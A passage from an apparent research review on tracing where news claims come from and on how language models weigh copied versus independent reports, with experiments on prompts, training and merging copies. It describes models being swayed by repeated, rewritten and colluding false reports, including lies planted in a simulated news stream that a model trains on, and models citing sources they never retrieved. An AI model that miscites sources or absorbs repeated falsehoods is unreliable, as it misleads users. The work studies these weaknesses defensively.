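With *p* = 0.7, the right answer is 70% if one report copies the other and 84.5% if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases because its input is the same. The midpoint, 77.2%, minimizes the largest possible error but is still wrong by 7.2 points in either case. Choosing an answer at random can't bring the average error below 7.2 points in both cases. No such rule can therefore both ignore every copy and give independent reports their full weight.

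Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, work out when the visible text is enough to group pages by origin. A rule that uses only the text can always recover the correct grouping if, and only if, all histories that could have produced the same text have the same grouping. The rule gives the same answer whenever the text is the same, so if two of those histories have different groupings, it must get at least one wrong. Otherwise, a lookup table from texts to groupings would work.

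The condition would hold if, for example, every newspaper had to print a story number that identified the origin of each claim. It fails if even one newspaper can omit the number, because its copied story could then look exactly like original reporting.

Neither result rules out useful guesses. Suppose half of all pairs of pages are copies and the other half are independent, with *p* still at 0.7. Copies always agree, while independent reports agree 58% of the time, so 63% of agreeing pairs are copies. A reader who knows this should put the probability of a toll at 75%, which is right on average, though too high for copies and too low for independent pairs. If the pages also share an odd phrase that is 20 times as common among copies as among independent pairs, the probability of copying rises to 97% and that of a toll falls to just over 70%.

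Detectors for copied and rewritten text rely on such regularities, so they can fail when publishers change their habits.

### When wording and ancestry disagree

The memo-based reports on which every similarity threshold failed came from a larger experiment in which Bara varied wording and ancestry separately. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports on its revenue came either from one memo or from four separate memos. Software then replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, giving the four explanations either similar or different vocabulary, but left the revenue estimates unchanged. The detector grouped explanations with similar meanings.

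| Change | Change in the average number of groups found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording to different wording | +1.425 | 1.363 to 1.485 |
| One memo to four memos | +0.040 | −0.045 to 0.120 |

A perfect detector would have scored 0 in the first row and +3 in the second. The mistakes also affected the final estimates. When four reports on one memo were worded differently rather than similarly, the system's 95% intervals contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often.

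Ancestry had a tiny effect largely because of the experiment's design, in which the stock text contained nothing from the memos. A real rewrite usually keeps names and figures that a detector could use. An earlier version of the experiment asked the model to write in different styles, but that changed how accurately it read the memos, so Bara separated the two steps. The result shows that a detector can respond almost entirely to the wrong signal, but not how often that happens on the web.

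### Three hard cases

Suppose two reporters separately phone the town treasurer, who misremembers the cost of the bridge as 48 million euros. Their articles have different wording and quotations, so a text comparison would probably classify them as independent. Tracing can reveal the shared origin if both articles name the treasurer. If one credits only "a town official", someone has to ask the reporter, who may have promised the source anonymity.

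Collusion is harder to expose. Two outlets might agree to report that the bridge has cracked, each with its own article and its own invented witness. Metales and colleagues inserted 513 false claims from colluding sources into real articles and ran their detectors on them. The detectors merged the colluding reports for only five of these claims, or 1.0%, about as often as they wrongly merged independent reports. This was to be expected, since the researchers had put the false claims in independently written articles.

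Tracing could uncover a common owner or payment behind the two outlets, but people usually collude in private. An investigator is more likely to find that the witnesses don't exist. That would discredit the claim without proving that the outlets coordinated.

Suppose two newspapers count the traffic on the bridge on different days, using the same type of counter. It records one vehicle for every two axles, so it counts a four-axle truck as two vehicles. Both newspapers therefore report too much traffic. Neither copied the other, and tracing their reports leads to two separate sets of measurements, but their errors are correlated because both newspapers used the same type of counter.

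As Bara points out, a record of where each report came from can't rule out a hidden common cause, such as two newspapers counting with the same flawed device. Tracing would help only if both newspapers described their equipment and the reader knew about its flaw. A count from video would be a better check than a third newspaper's count made with the same device.

### Trace one claim at a time

Because independence can differ from one claim to the next, Liu and colleagues define origins separately for each claim. The engineering magazine that rewrote the wire story and the weekly paper that read the construction contract might compare like this:

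| Claim | Magazine's origin | Weekly paper's origin | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge cost 48 or 84 million euros | Wire story | Construction contract | Independent |
| It opens on Saturday | Town's press release | Town's press release | Dependent |
| Its steel resists rust | Own interview with an engineer | Supplier's brochure | Independent, unless the engineer relied on the brochure |

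A single label for the whole page would be wrong for at least one row. The tracer should therefore begin with the exact sentence that contains the claim and look for the attribution closest to it. Several kinds of clue can then lead further back:

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agency credit or dateline | The story came from an agency | Newspapers remove credits, and a credit may apply to only some of the paragraphs |
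| Publication time | The later page may have copied the earlier one | Sites may show the time of an update, and a newspaper can publish an agency's story before the agency's own site does |
| Link or citation | The author used the linked page | The page may not contain the claim, or the author may have found it elsewhere |
| Named person or document | Where the fact came from | Two articles may describe one person differently, and a reporter can take a quotation from another article |
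| Ownership record | The outlets may share articles | Newspapers with one owner also report separately, and records go out of date |
| Shared odd error | One page copied the other, or both used one source | Some errors are common, and the same software can introduce one into both articles |

The clues work best together. In the bridge example, the travel site links to the engineering magazine. The magazine mentions only "media reports", but it misspells the builder's name the same way as the two newspapers, which credit the agency in their opening lines. The broadcaster gives no credit, but its four paragraphs match the newspapers word for word. So all five pages probably got the cost from the wire story.

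Suppose many pages repeat a figure of 48 million from a wire story, which attributes it to the town treasurer. Someone tracing the claim then looks up the town's accounts, which show 84 million. It now hardly matters how many pages give the other figure. Tracing is often most useful because it leads to evidence that can settle the question, regardless of what it reveals about the number of sources.

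### Citations that skip a step

Following citations backwards can give a false picture of how a claim travelled. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes a pilot in which a reviewer checked 33 citations made by language models. In 20 of them, the model cited a source it had never retrieved and took at least part of the claim from an intermediary it had retrieved. Anyone who followed those citations would miss the intermediary, where an error could have entered.

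Twelve of the other citations named a source that the model had retrieved. For five of these, the reviewer found no support for the claim in the excerpt supplied. The excerpts may have been too short, but anyone tracing a claim has to check what each source in the chain says as well as its address.

*Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) proposes automating that check for academic papers. A language model follows a chain of citations and judges at each step whether the citing paper has preserved its source's meaning. Academic papers suit this approach because they list their references, but many connections between them are not explicitly marked. For *LINEAGE* (2026), a set of test tasks about how AI methods build on one another, a language model had to extract those relations from each paper's text. News articles often have neither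 a reference list nor a description of the method.

### How well models read attributions

An automatic tracer must first identify whom an article credits. At Santa Clara University, Vincent, Shi and Fang tested 13 models on this task in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (2026). Trained students had marked 645 sourced statements in 43 news articles, along with each source's type, name, title and "justification", the text that explains why the reporter used that source.

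| Element | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced statement | 62% | 84% |
| Type of source | 88% | 93% |
| Name of source | 80% | 90% |
| Title of source | 80% | 89% |
| Justification | 28% | 56% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most sourced statements, and the only other models to reach 80% were two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models did well when an article used quotation marks or a phrase such as "according to". They had more trouble with indirect speech and statements from unnamed groups. Three models missed a sentence that began "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests".

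The high scores for names and titles appear to cover only the statements that the models found, leaving out those they missed. If so, even the best models attached the right name to only about two thirds of all sourced statements.

The weak results for justification matter most for tracing, because a justification often indicates how the source could know the fact. All 17 statements from anonymous sources had one, and it may be the only clue to whether two anonymous sources are the same person. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the benchmark covers only what an article discloses, so a model could score perfectly and still not detect that a reporter had taken a quotation from a rival's website without saying so.

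Finding the attributions in each article still leaves the job of connecting them. *LaunderBench* includes a test of this in which every page states which other page it cites. Twelve models had to identify the original pages and count them. In 100 scenarios the pages led back to one origin, and in 100 matched scenarios, which differed in only two citations, they led back to two. These are the results for six of the models:

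| Model | Correct with one shared origin | Correct with two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve models did worse when the pages shared an origin, and none did better. In those cases, a mistake would make copies look like corroboration. The strongest models solved the task completely, so following a documented chain is no longer a serious obstacle for them. On the web, however, they would first have to find the chain. Links, dates and similar wording can help, but *LaunderBench* notes that each can be missing or wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents record their evidence, describes reliably tracing claims through changes in wording as an unsolved problem.

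### What a signed record certifies

Publishers can make tracing easier by attaching a signed record to what they publish. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI. Its records, called manifests, contain statements about a file's origin and edits. A digital signature lets software detect changes to those statements.

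Most early uses of the C2PA standard involved images, but it now supports text too, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a guide for news organisations from IPTC, a media standards body. The software that produces a file signs the manifest, and the publisher can add its own signature to identify itself.

A valid signature certifies that the manifest hasn't changed since someone signed it with a particular key. It doesn't certify that the manifest's statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers but doesn't judge the quality or truth of their work. The integrity check also ignores any part of the file within a designated "exclusion range", as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical analysis of the standard, points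 out.

If the agency in the bridge example had signed its wire story, a reader could confirm that the agency had published the figure of 48 million and that nobody had altered it later. The signature would be valid even if the figure were wrong. If a newspaper reprinted the file with its manifest intact, a reader could easily trace the copy to the agency. But the magazine retold the story in its own words, so it could sign its article as a new work without mentioning the agency. The reader would then have two valid signatures for a cost that came from one origin.

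A search assistant can infer very little from a missing manifest. Signing is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Watermarks can reconnect some files with a stored copy. IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will eventually be a sign that content may not be trustworthy. An assistant that applied this rule now would penalise honest publishers who haven't adopted the standard, possibly including the town's weekly paper.

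### When to stop and report that independence is unknown

How far back to trace a claim depends on which error the tracer is checking for. The treasurer and the construction contract are separate checks on whether the agency's reporter wrote the number down correctly. But both give the town's own account, so the tracer needs an outside auditor or the builder's invoices to check whether the town has hidden part of the cost.

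Tracing can also stop when further work wouldn't change the decision. Suppose five pages report that a bridge will charge a toll. Three lead back to one wire story, and the other two cite no source. Those two may have copied the wire story, or their reporters may each have asked the town, so the five pages have between one and three origins. If each origin is right 80% of the time and the question starts at even odds, the odds of a toll are between 4 to 1 and 64 to 1. Even 4 to 1 is enough for a driver deciding whether to carry coins, but a newspaper about to print the claim should call the town.

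Bara recommends combining reports conservatively when their dependence is unknown. Here the cautious choice is 4 to 1, which undercounts the corroboration if the other two reporters did ask the town. More tracing may not resolve the doubt, because a page may have disappeared or a journalist may be protecting a source. Publishers also have a reason to hide what they copied if search assistants give more weight to independent reports. Bara suggests that cryptography might one day let journalists prove that two reports have different sources without naming either, but leaves the design as an open problem.

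A system needs a way to record that it doesn't know where a page got a claim. If it can only put pages in the same copy group or in different ones, it risks a false merge or a false split with every page it can't trace. For each claim and each pair of pages, it should record "same origin", "separate origins" or "unknown", along with the last step the tracer could confirm. Metales and colleagues argue that a model learning from news should be able to wait when it decides there isn't enough independent evidence yet. A search assistant usually has to answer at once, but it can still tell the user, for example, that three of five pages repeat one agency's story and that it couldn't find out where the other two got the claim.

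## Telling or training a model to discount shared sources

Once a system detects that several pages share an origin, the easiest way to use that information is to add a sentence about it to the model's prompt and leave the pages unchanged. This changes some models' answers too much and others' not at all.

### Notes and provenance tables

Metales and colleagues added a note to some of their prompts about invented people. It stated that all the reports reprinted one wire story and were one source. In another version, they replaced the note with a table that listed each report's outlet and the number of the wire story it came from, without any instruction. These are the shares of false claims that each judge model accepted:

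| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies and the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies and the table | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three copies and a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three different wordings and a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

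The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. The table affected Llama 3.2 but not phi4. Both affected Gemini 2.5 Flash when the reports were identical, but the note about rewrites had almost no effect on it. A note would be most useful for rewrites, because their wording doesn't show that they share an origin.

With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim about invented people, but it also rejected every true one. If it had counted the three copies as one source, it should have accepted about 64% of the false claims, as it did after a single report. The note gives no reason to think the wire story is wrong, but the model apparently treated it as a warning about the claim. It followed notes in only one direction, since falsely telling it that the reports were independent didn't raise its acceptance rate.

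The forced choice between True and False made this look worse than it was. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer Unsure, it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after a single report, so it treated the two cases almost alike. A designer who adds such a note should therefore let the model answer Unsure. The note also has to be accurate, because a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro may reject a claim that two reporters confirmed separately if the note wrongly attributes their reports to one source.

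### Telling a model to count each source once

A designer can give the model a rule, such as counting each source once, rather than just noting that reports share an origin and leaving the model to work out what that implies. Shao and colleagues tested this rule on artificial cases for which they could calculate the correct probability. Each case had two sources, with three reports per source, and they instructed the model to use only the earliest report from each. In the prompt, they also gave the model information about how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on one another.

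A model can follow this rule perfectly and still move away from the correct probability. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and two sources supply three reports each. Each report is right 65% of the time, and all six say yes. If the reports err independently, the correct probability of yes is 97.6%, but counting one report per source gives 77.5%. The 77.5% figure is correct if each source's three reports are exact copies.

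When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error grew by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. When the reports were exact copies, the instruction changed nothing because both models already discounted them correctly.

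Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight, which is the fault the instruction is meant to correct. The table compares its mean squared error with that of a perfect calculator that applies a fixed rule:

| Dependence between a source's reports | Calculator counts every report | Calculator counts the first report | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
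| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

Haiku followed the rule about equally often at the two extremes, in 727 and 729 of 744 cases. The instruction roughly tripled Haiku's error when the reports were independent and almost eliminated it when they were copies.

GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. Its original answers had stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them somewhat closer to the correct ones. Among these four models, the instruction helped least where it was followed most often, so a developer who checked only whether models followed it would have ranked them in reverse order of benefit.

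The rule loses some accuracy because it uses only each source's earliest report. If a source's first report is a yes and the next two are noes, the rule counts a yes, although the three together are equivalent to a single no. Giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, would cut a perfect calculator's error from 0.0447 to 0.0188 when the reports err independently.

The instruction should therefore apply only to copies, not to every article that credits the same source. If three of an agency's correspondents separately ask different officials about a bridge toll, the model should count all three reports, even though each article credits the agency. Reports based on separate readings of one document fall between copies and independent reports.

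Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note saying that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models but helped little, reducing Haiku's error on exact copies by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the strict instruction. They cite similar evidence from *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), in which statements about sources weakened models' response to distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in natural log-odds. This side effect was small, equivalent to a 4% to 11% reduction in the odds.

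The strong results for Opus and Sol depended on the disclosed numbers. With those numbers, both models came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all 998 cases. In a follow-up that withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence only in words, Opus came that close in 319 cases and Sol in 435. A search assistant reading web pages would have even less information.

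### Two papers from one clinical trial

Medical research contains many partly dependent reports because one trial can lead to several papers. A later paper may add longer follow-up or another outcome, but it doesn't add a second trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models distinguish between new information from the same trial and evidence from a separate trial.

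One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In the first task, it also gets a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE, and has to pick the independent one. In the second task, in a new conversation, it gets only one of the added papers and has to judge the combined evidence. Its answer includes a field for whether the added paper provides independent corroboration.

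GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 30 attempts across three such cases, but in the second task it marked the paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It correctly handled all 45 controls that added either an exact repeat or nothing, so the errors didn't come from failing to notice simple repetition. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same gap between the two tasks in some cases.

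The first task is easier in one respect, because the question prompts the model to look for a shared trial. A model that miscounts the trials in the second task may still reach the right verdict, since the later paper may be good evidence for the claim.

In two further cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues gave the models study identifiers and told them to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5, which had made the error in four of five attempts in each case, then made none. Ministral went from five errors to none on lung cancer but gave no valid answers to the corresponding HIV question. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error every time, with or without the identifiers and instruction.

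GPT-5.5 still gave weight to the independent trial in every attempt, so the grouping didn't make it discount all new evidence, as the one-source note seems to have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the evidence for the improvement comes from very few cases. Repeating a question five times shows whether an answer is stable, but not whether it would hold for other trials. The identifiers and the instruction also appeared together, so either could have caused the improvement.

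An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that telling a model how to weigh evidence matters as well as giving it the evidence. They gave three Qwen models a structured record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. In the two models with 27 billion parameters, the principle raised sensitivity to the sources' past accuracy by 39 and 47 percentage points. The model with 9 billion parameters showed no comparable increase, but its sensitivity to shared records changed. A prompt that helps one model use sources' past accuracy may therefore have a different effect on another.

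### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling models to consider who supported each answer and to disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repeated tables, but usually not enough to restore the preferences the models had shown without repetition. When instructions fail, a developer with access to a model's parameters can train it instead.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. The teacher was the original model, and the student was an adjustable copy of it. Each training example had two versions of a prompt, one of which repeated a table. The student learned to answer the version with the repeated table as the teacher had answered the version without the repetition. A smaller part of the training kept the student's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's.

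Training needed only 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. In tests that set a government agency against an unnamed source, combining the training with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

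The student learned to reproduce the teacher's preferences, whether or not they were sensible. The training also contained no examples in which agreement should count. After training, the effect of two social media users with identical tables was closer to the effect of two users named above a single table. If those users had gathered their information separately, the model might now give their agreement too little weight. The tests used short tables and two fixed answers, so they don't show how the model would handle news articles.

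### Training a model to use provenance

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to teach a model to ignore repeated evidence and respond to new evidence. Their prompts state where every report came from. In one example, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65%. Ava, who got 8 of 10 earlier measurements right, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without checking the valve.

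The method starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, and Ava's record then gives her an expected accuracy of 75%. Her report multiplies the odds that the valve is open by 3, which raises the probability to 85%. Cleo's report should not change the probability, because she is only repeating Ava's. Ben was right in 5 of 6 earlier measurements. If he then makes his own check and also finds the valve open, the probability should rise to 94%, whether or not Cleo and several others have repeated Ava's report.

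Ordinary training gives a model separate examples with correct probabilities. The new method also compares related examples. It penalises the model for changing its answer when someone only repeats a report, and for responding to new evidence by the wrong amount. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, both ways:

| Error, in log-odds | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, new method | Phi-4-mini, ordinary | Phi-4-mini, new method |
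|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after eight repeats | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

For a model that starts at 50%, a change of 1.01 in log-odds would move its answer to 73% (or 27%), while a change of 0.09 would move it only to 52% (or 48%). With the new method, the models still responded differently to a repeated report and a new measurement, so they were not simply ignoring everything. In matched tests, the difference between the two responses was about 78% of the correct size for Qwen and 77% for Phi, compared with 3% and 7% after ordinary training.

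The comparison with ordinary training probably makes the new method look better than it is. Ordinary training used seven versions of each example, none with a repeated report. Those models were trained only on reports that added evidence, so it isn't surprising that they treated repeats as evidence too. The new method used 13 versions, so it also used more computation. A fairer test would include repeated reports with correct probabilities in the ordinary training.

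The benefit also shrank when the starting probabilities and accuracy records contained numbers outside the training range. In those cases, the method reduced the error in how the models responded to new evidence by only 11% to 14%, and their probabilities for individual examples became slightly worse. More importantly for web search, the method needs correct provenance in the prompt. Huang and colleagues did not test missing or false provenance, and a page that falsely describes its reporting as original might easily mislead a model trained to rely on provenance labels.

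### A paired test for a builder

The same instruction can help one model and harm another, so a builder has to test it on the model in question. Shao and colleagues show that a builder can do this by knowing only whether each claim turned out to be true, without knowing its correct probability.

The builder collects claims with known answers and the pages the product retrieved for them. The model gives a probability for each claim twice, with and without the instruction to discount shared sources, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Each answer gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). The gain is the average score without the instruction minus the average score with it.

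Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 90% without the instruction and 70% with it. The instruction worsens the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.09 if the claim is true and improves it from 0.81 to 0.49 if the claim is false. Across many such claims, the instruction improves the average score if fewer than 80% are true, because 70% is then closer than 90% to the share that are true.

Single outcomes are noisy, so the test needs many claims. If the two answers typically differ by 20 percentage points and about 80% of the claims are true, the gain has a margin of error of about 0.02 with 250 claims. Claims from the same news story tend to turn out true or false together, so the builder should treat each story as one unit when calculating the margin. Shao and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a gain would justify the cost of the longer prompt, and adopting the instruction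 only if the measured gain minus its margin of error exceeds that threshold.

As in a product audit, the builder should include some true claims in the test. If every claim were false, the one-source note would seem to work perfectly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but if half were true, the model would be right about half the time with or without the note. The builder should also report results separately for exact copies, rewrites, partly dependent reports and independent reports. For Haiku, the average gain over an equal mixture of exact copies and independent reports would be almost zero, which would hide a large benefit on one and an equally large loss on the other.

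The test should use the product's real answer format. In a later run, with instructions not to show reasoning, the number of nearly exact answers from Haiku fell from 375 to 75 out of 998, although that run also took place at a different time. If a product gives only yes-or-no answers, the builder can compare error rates instead of Brier scores. The builder should repeat the test after changing the model or prompt. Establishing which claims are true will usually cost more than running the test. The 14,400 requests that Shao and colleagues sent to each commercial model cost between $0.43 for Luna and $80.06 for Opus.

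## Merging copies before the model reads them

A system that has sorted pages into copy groups can give the model one entry per group, instead of giving it every copy and relying on it to follow a prompt instruction to discount them. In the bridge example, the model would get the agency's figure of 48 million once, however many of the five pages the search engine returned.

Merging copies works even with a model that ignores instructions. Liu and colleagues gave three small models 47 factual questions, each with two records from separate sources for the right answer and one record for a wrong answer. Showing the wrong record eight times instead of once lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 27 percentage points. When the prompt also listed which records shared a source and told the model to count each source once, accuracy fell by another 7 points. Deleting the repeats necessarily restored the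 original accuracy, because the prompt was then identical to the original one. The repeats lowered the two Qwen models' accuracy by only 1 and 4 points, so deleting them could make little difference.

Merging exact copies may bring a similarly small benefit with other models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than their response to single messages would predict. Merging reworded copies is probably more useful, since they persuaded even Gemini 2.5 Pro.

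### What to put in the entry

Metales and colleagues keep the earliest report in each group and drop the rest. This is simple, and the assistant can link to the entry because it is a real published page. But it loses whatever the later reports add. If the agency corrects 48 million to 84 million and the newspapers update their pages, the system may keep only the wrong figure.

When the reports in a group disagree, the system can take a vote among them. In the artificial cases of Shao and colleagues, where three imperfect reports pass on one source's judgment, voting has less than a quarter of the mean squared error of keeping the first report at a dependence of 0.3, and about a tenth at 0.6. A vote still loses the extra evidence from reports that agree without being exact copies. It would also fail on the correction if most of the newspapers hadn't updated their pages.

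Liu and colleagues recommend merging a group's distinct content into one entry. The system removes exact duplicates, joins the remaining passages and limits how much the entry can contribute. This would keep both the correction and the magazine's interview with an engineer. A longer entry can be more persuasive, however. When Liu and colleagues expanded an entry from 40 to 160 words of one document, four models moved 3 to 30 percentage points further toward the answer it supported. Some of that shift is legitimate, since the added words contained more evidence. But rewrites aren't exact duplicates, so joining them would state the same claim several times within one entry. Repeating a table from a single source was enough to sway the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, so the system should state each fact once and note any disagreement.

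A discount by group size keeps every report but reduces its weight. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes that a model read each source separately and record its conclusion, a reliability category, a reason and the source's provenance. A fixed formula then combines these records. If *m* reports share an origin, the formula multiplies each one's evidence, in log-odds, by

1 / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

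where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The group's total weight is then the effective number of sources, and Bara points out that the discount is exact under the same conditions as that formula.

The designer has to know ρ, and setting it too low gives copies too much weight. Ten exact copies count as 2.7 sources if the designer sets ρ to 0.3 instead of 1. The discount is also wrong for a group that disagrees. In the cases that Shao and colleagues built, two yeses and a no from one source should count as one full yes, but with ρ at 0.3 the discount reduces them to 0.63 of a yes. The discount also requires a program that adds up numbers, because a designer can't reliably tell a language model to give a paragraph 63% of its usual weight. Wu derived the formula but hasn't deployed it, and the system that the paper evaluates still uses a weighted vote.

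Two other 2026 proposals discount evidence according to its lineage, the route by which it reached the system. *Consensus Is Not Evidence* addresses separate searches that return some of the same documents. According to Shao and colleagues, its program combines the results outside the model and includes a factor for the overlap. Liu and colleagues report that Rahadi's position paper, *Counting copies as evidence*, proposes estimating a graph of which evidence derives from which, then discounting groups of copies when combining answers.

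Any method that puts each page in exactly one group has trouble with pages whose claims have different origins. Liu and colleagues therefore split such a page into separate claims before grouping, so the same page can appear in several entries.

### How record boundaries change a model's answer

How a system divides text into records also affects how much weight a source gets. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the record boundaries while keeping the words the same. They showed a model four 40-word passages from one document, either as a single 160-word record or as four records, and did the same with passages from four separate sources. The prompt also contained evidence for the opposite answer. They measured the probability the model gave to the answer the passages supported, compared with the opposite answer.

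The test used 66 claims with evidence that crowd workers had sorted and 138 disputed questions with web pages. Across four models and both sets, splitting one document into four records to imitate a false split added 10 to 33 percentage points to its influence. Merging four sources into one record to imitate a false merge reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. The four sources had different texts and, in the web set, came from different sites, but nobody had checked that their authors gathered information separately.

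Four records also bring three more headers, labels and separators than one record does, which added 43 to 63 tokens (the units of text a model reads) to the prompt. These might have affected the answer by themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every prompt had the same six labelled slots. Four of the slots were for the passages. In one version, all 160 words filled the first slot and the other three were empty, and in the other version each slot held 40 words. Blank characters at the end made the prompts exactly equal in length. The table gives the results for the 138 web questions, in percentage points:

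| Model | Gain from splitting one source | Same, equal format | Loss from merging four sources | Same, equal format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.2 | 8.3 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.4 | 10.0 | 31.6 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.3 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 1.5 |

Over both sets of claims, the 16 effects in the control ranged from 0.6 to 13.3 points. All were in the expected direction, and 12 were clearly different from zero. So most of the original effect seems to come from the added headers and labels, though the empty slots may also have changed how the models read the prompt. Both sets of figures matter to a designer, because a real system that splits a source also adds the headers.

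These probabilities come from scoring two fixed answers, which isn't how people use a search assistant. But in a related test where three models wrote their own answers, showing a record four times instead of once moved the answer toward that record in 16% to 21% more cases.

Merging copies doesn't always reduce their influence. Liu and colleagues also invented 48 pairs of products and wrote four texts in different genres from one marketing brief. In the equal format, splitting these texts into four records raised their influence by 18 points for Qwen3-8B, 10 for Qwen3-4B and 27 for Phi-4-mini, but lowered it by 4 for Mistral-7B. With texts from four independent sources, Qwen3-8B gave slightly more weight to the merged version on average, but the result depended on order. Four records had 41 points more influence than one in the original order and 50 points less in the reverse order. A designer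 who merges copies therefore still has to test how the model responds, with the entries in more than one order.

### Why counting groups isn't enough

A designer might be tempted to give the model only a count, such as "two sources support 84 million". Liu and colleagues show that this can discard the information that matters. Suppose that two sources make four statements between them:

1. The bridge cost 84 million euros.
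2. The figure comes from the signed contract.
3. The bridge cost 48 million euros.
4. The figure comes from memory.

84 million has better support if statements 1 and 2 come from the same source, while 48 million has better support if statements 2 and 3 do. Both cases have two groups with two statements each, so counts can't distinguish them, and the system has to preserve which facts came together.

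A correct count may also have little effect on the model. Liu and colleagues gave three models a summary stating that two sources supported one answer and one source supported the other. With only that summary, the models chose the answer with two sources in 75% to 100% of cases. When the prompt also contained the original factual question, they chose it in only 53% to 57% of cases, barely above chance.

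A count of supporters also leaves out the sources that could have supported the claim but didn't. Wu gives an example that fits the bridge toll. Suppose the chance of a toll is 20% before anyone reads a page. If there is a toll, each independent source reports it with probability 0.9, and if there isn't, with probability 0.2. When two of three sources report a toll, the probability that there is one is about 39%. When two of six do, it is about 0.1%, because four sources that would probably have mentioned a toll if there were one didn't. A rule that accepts any claim with two supporters treats both cases the same, and it becomes less strict as the system reads more sources. Wu calls this count-scale drift. It disappears if silence is uninformative, as it would be if the other four articles were about the bridge's architecture.

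### Counting rules in a simulated news stream

Metales and colleagues tested counting rules on a small language model that kept learning from a simulated news stream. Over 30 simulated days, the stream carried reports about 671 claims: 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to known facts, and 171 lies. Half of the true claims came from one origin, 30% from two and 20% from three. Copy counts followed the sizes of copy groups in the researchers' archive of real news.

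In the first of three versions of the stream, each lie had one origin and ten copies. In the second, the ten copies were rewrites. In the third, two colluding outlets each published the lie. An acceptance rule had to approve each claim before the model trained on it. Some rules counted reports or copy groups, while others used a judge model to read the reports. The simulated detector recognised each ordinary copy with 92% probability and never recognised a rewrite, which matched the real detector's performance.

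| Acceptance rule | Truths | Copied lies | Rewritten lies | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two copy groups | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 reads all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 reads one report per group | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
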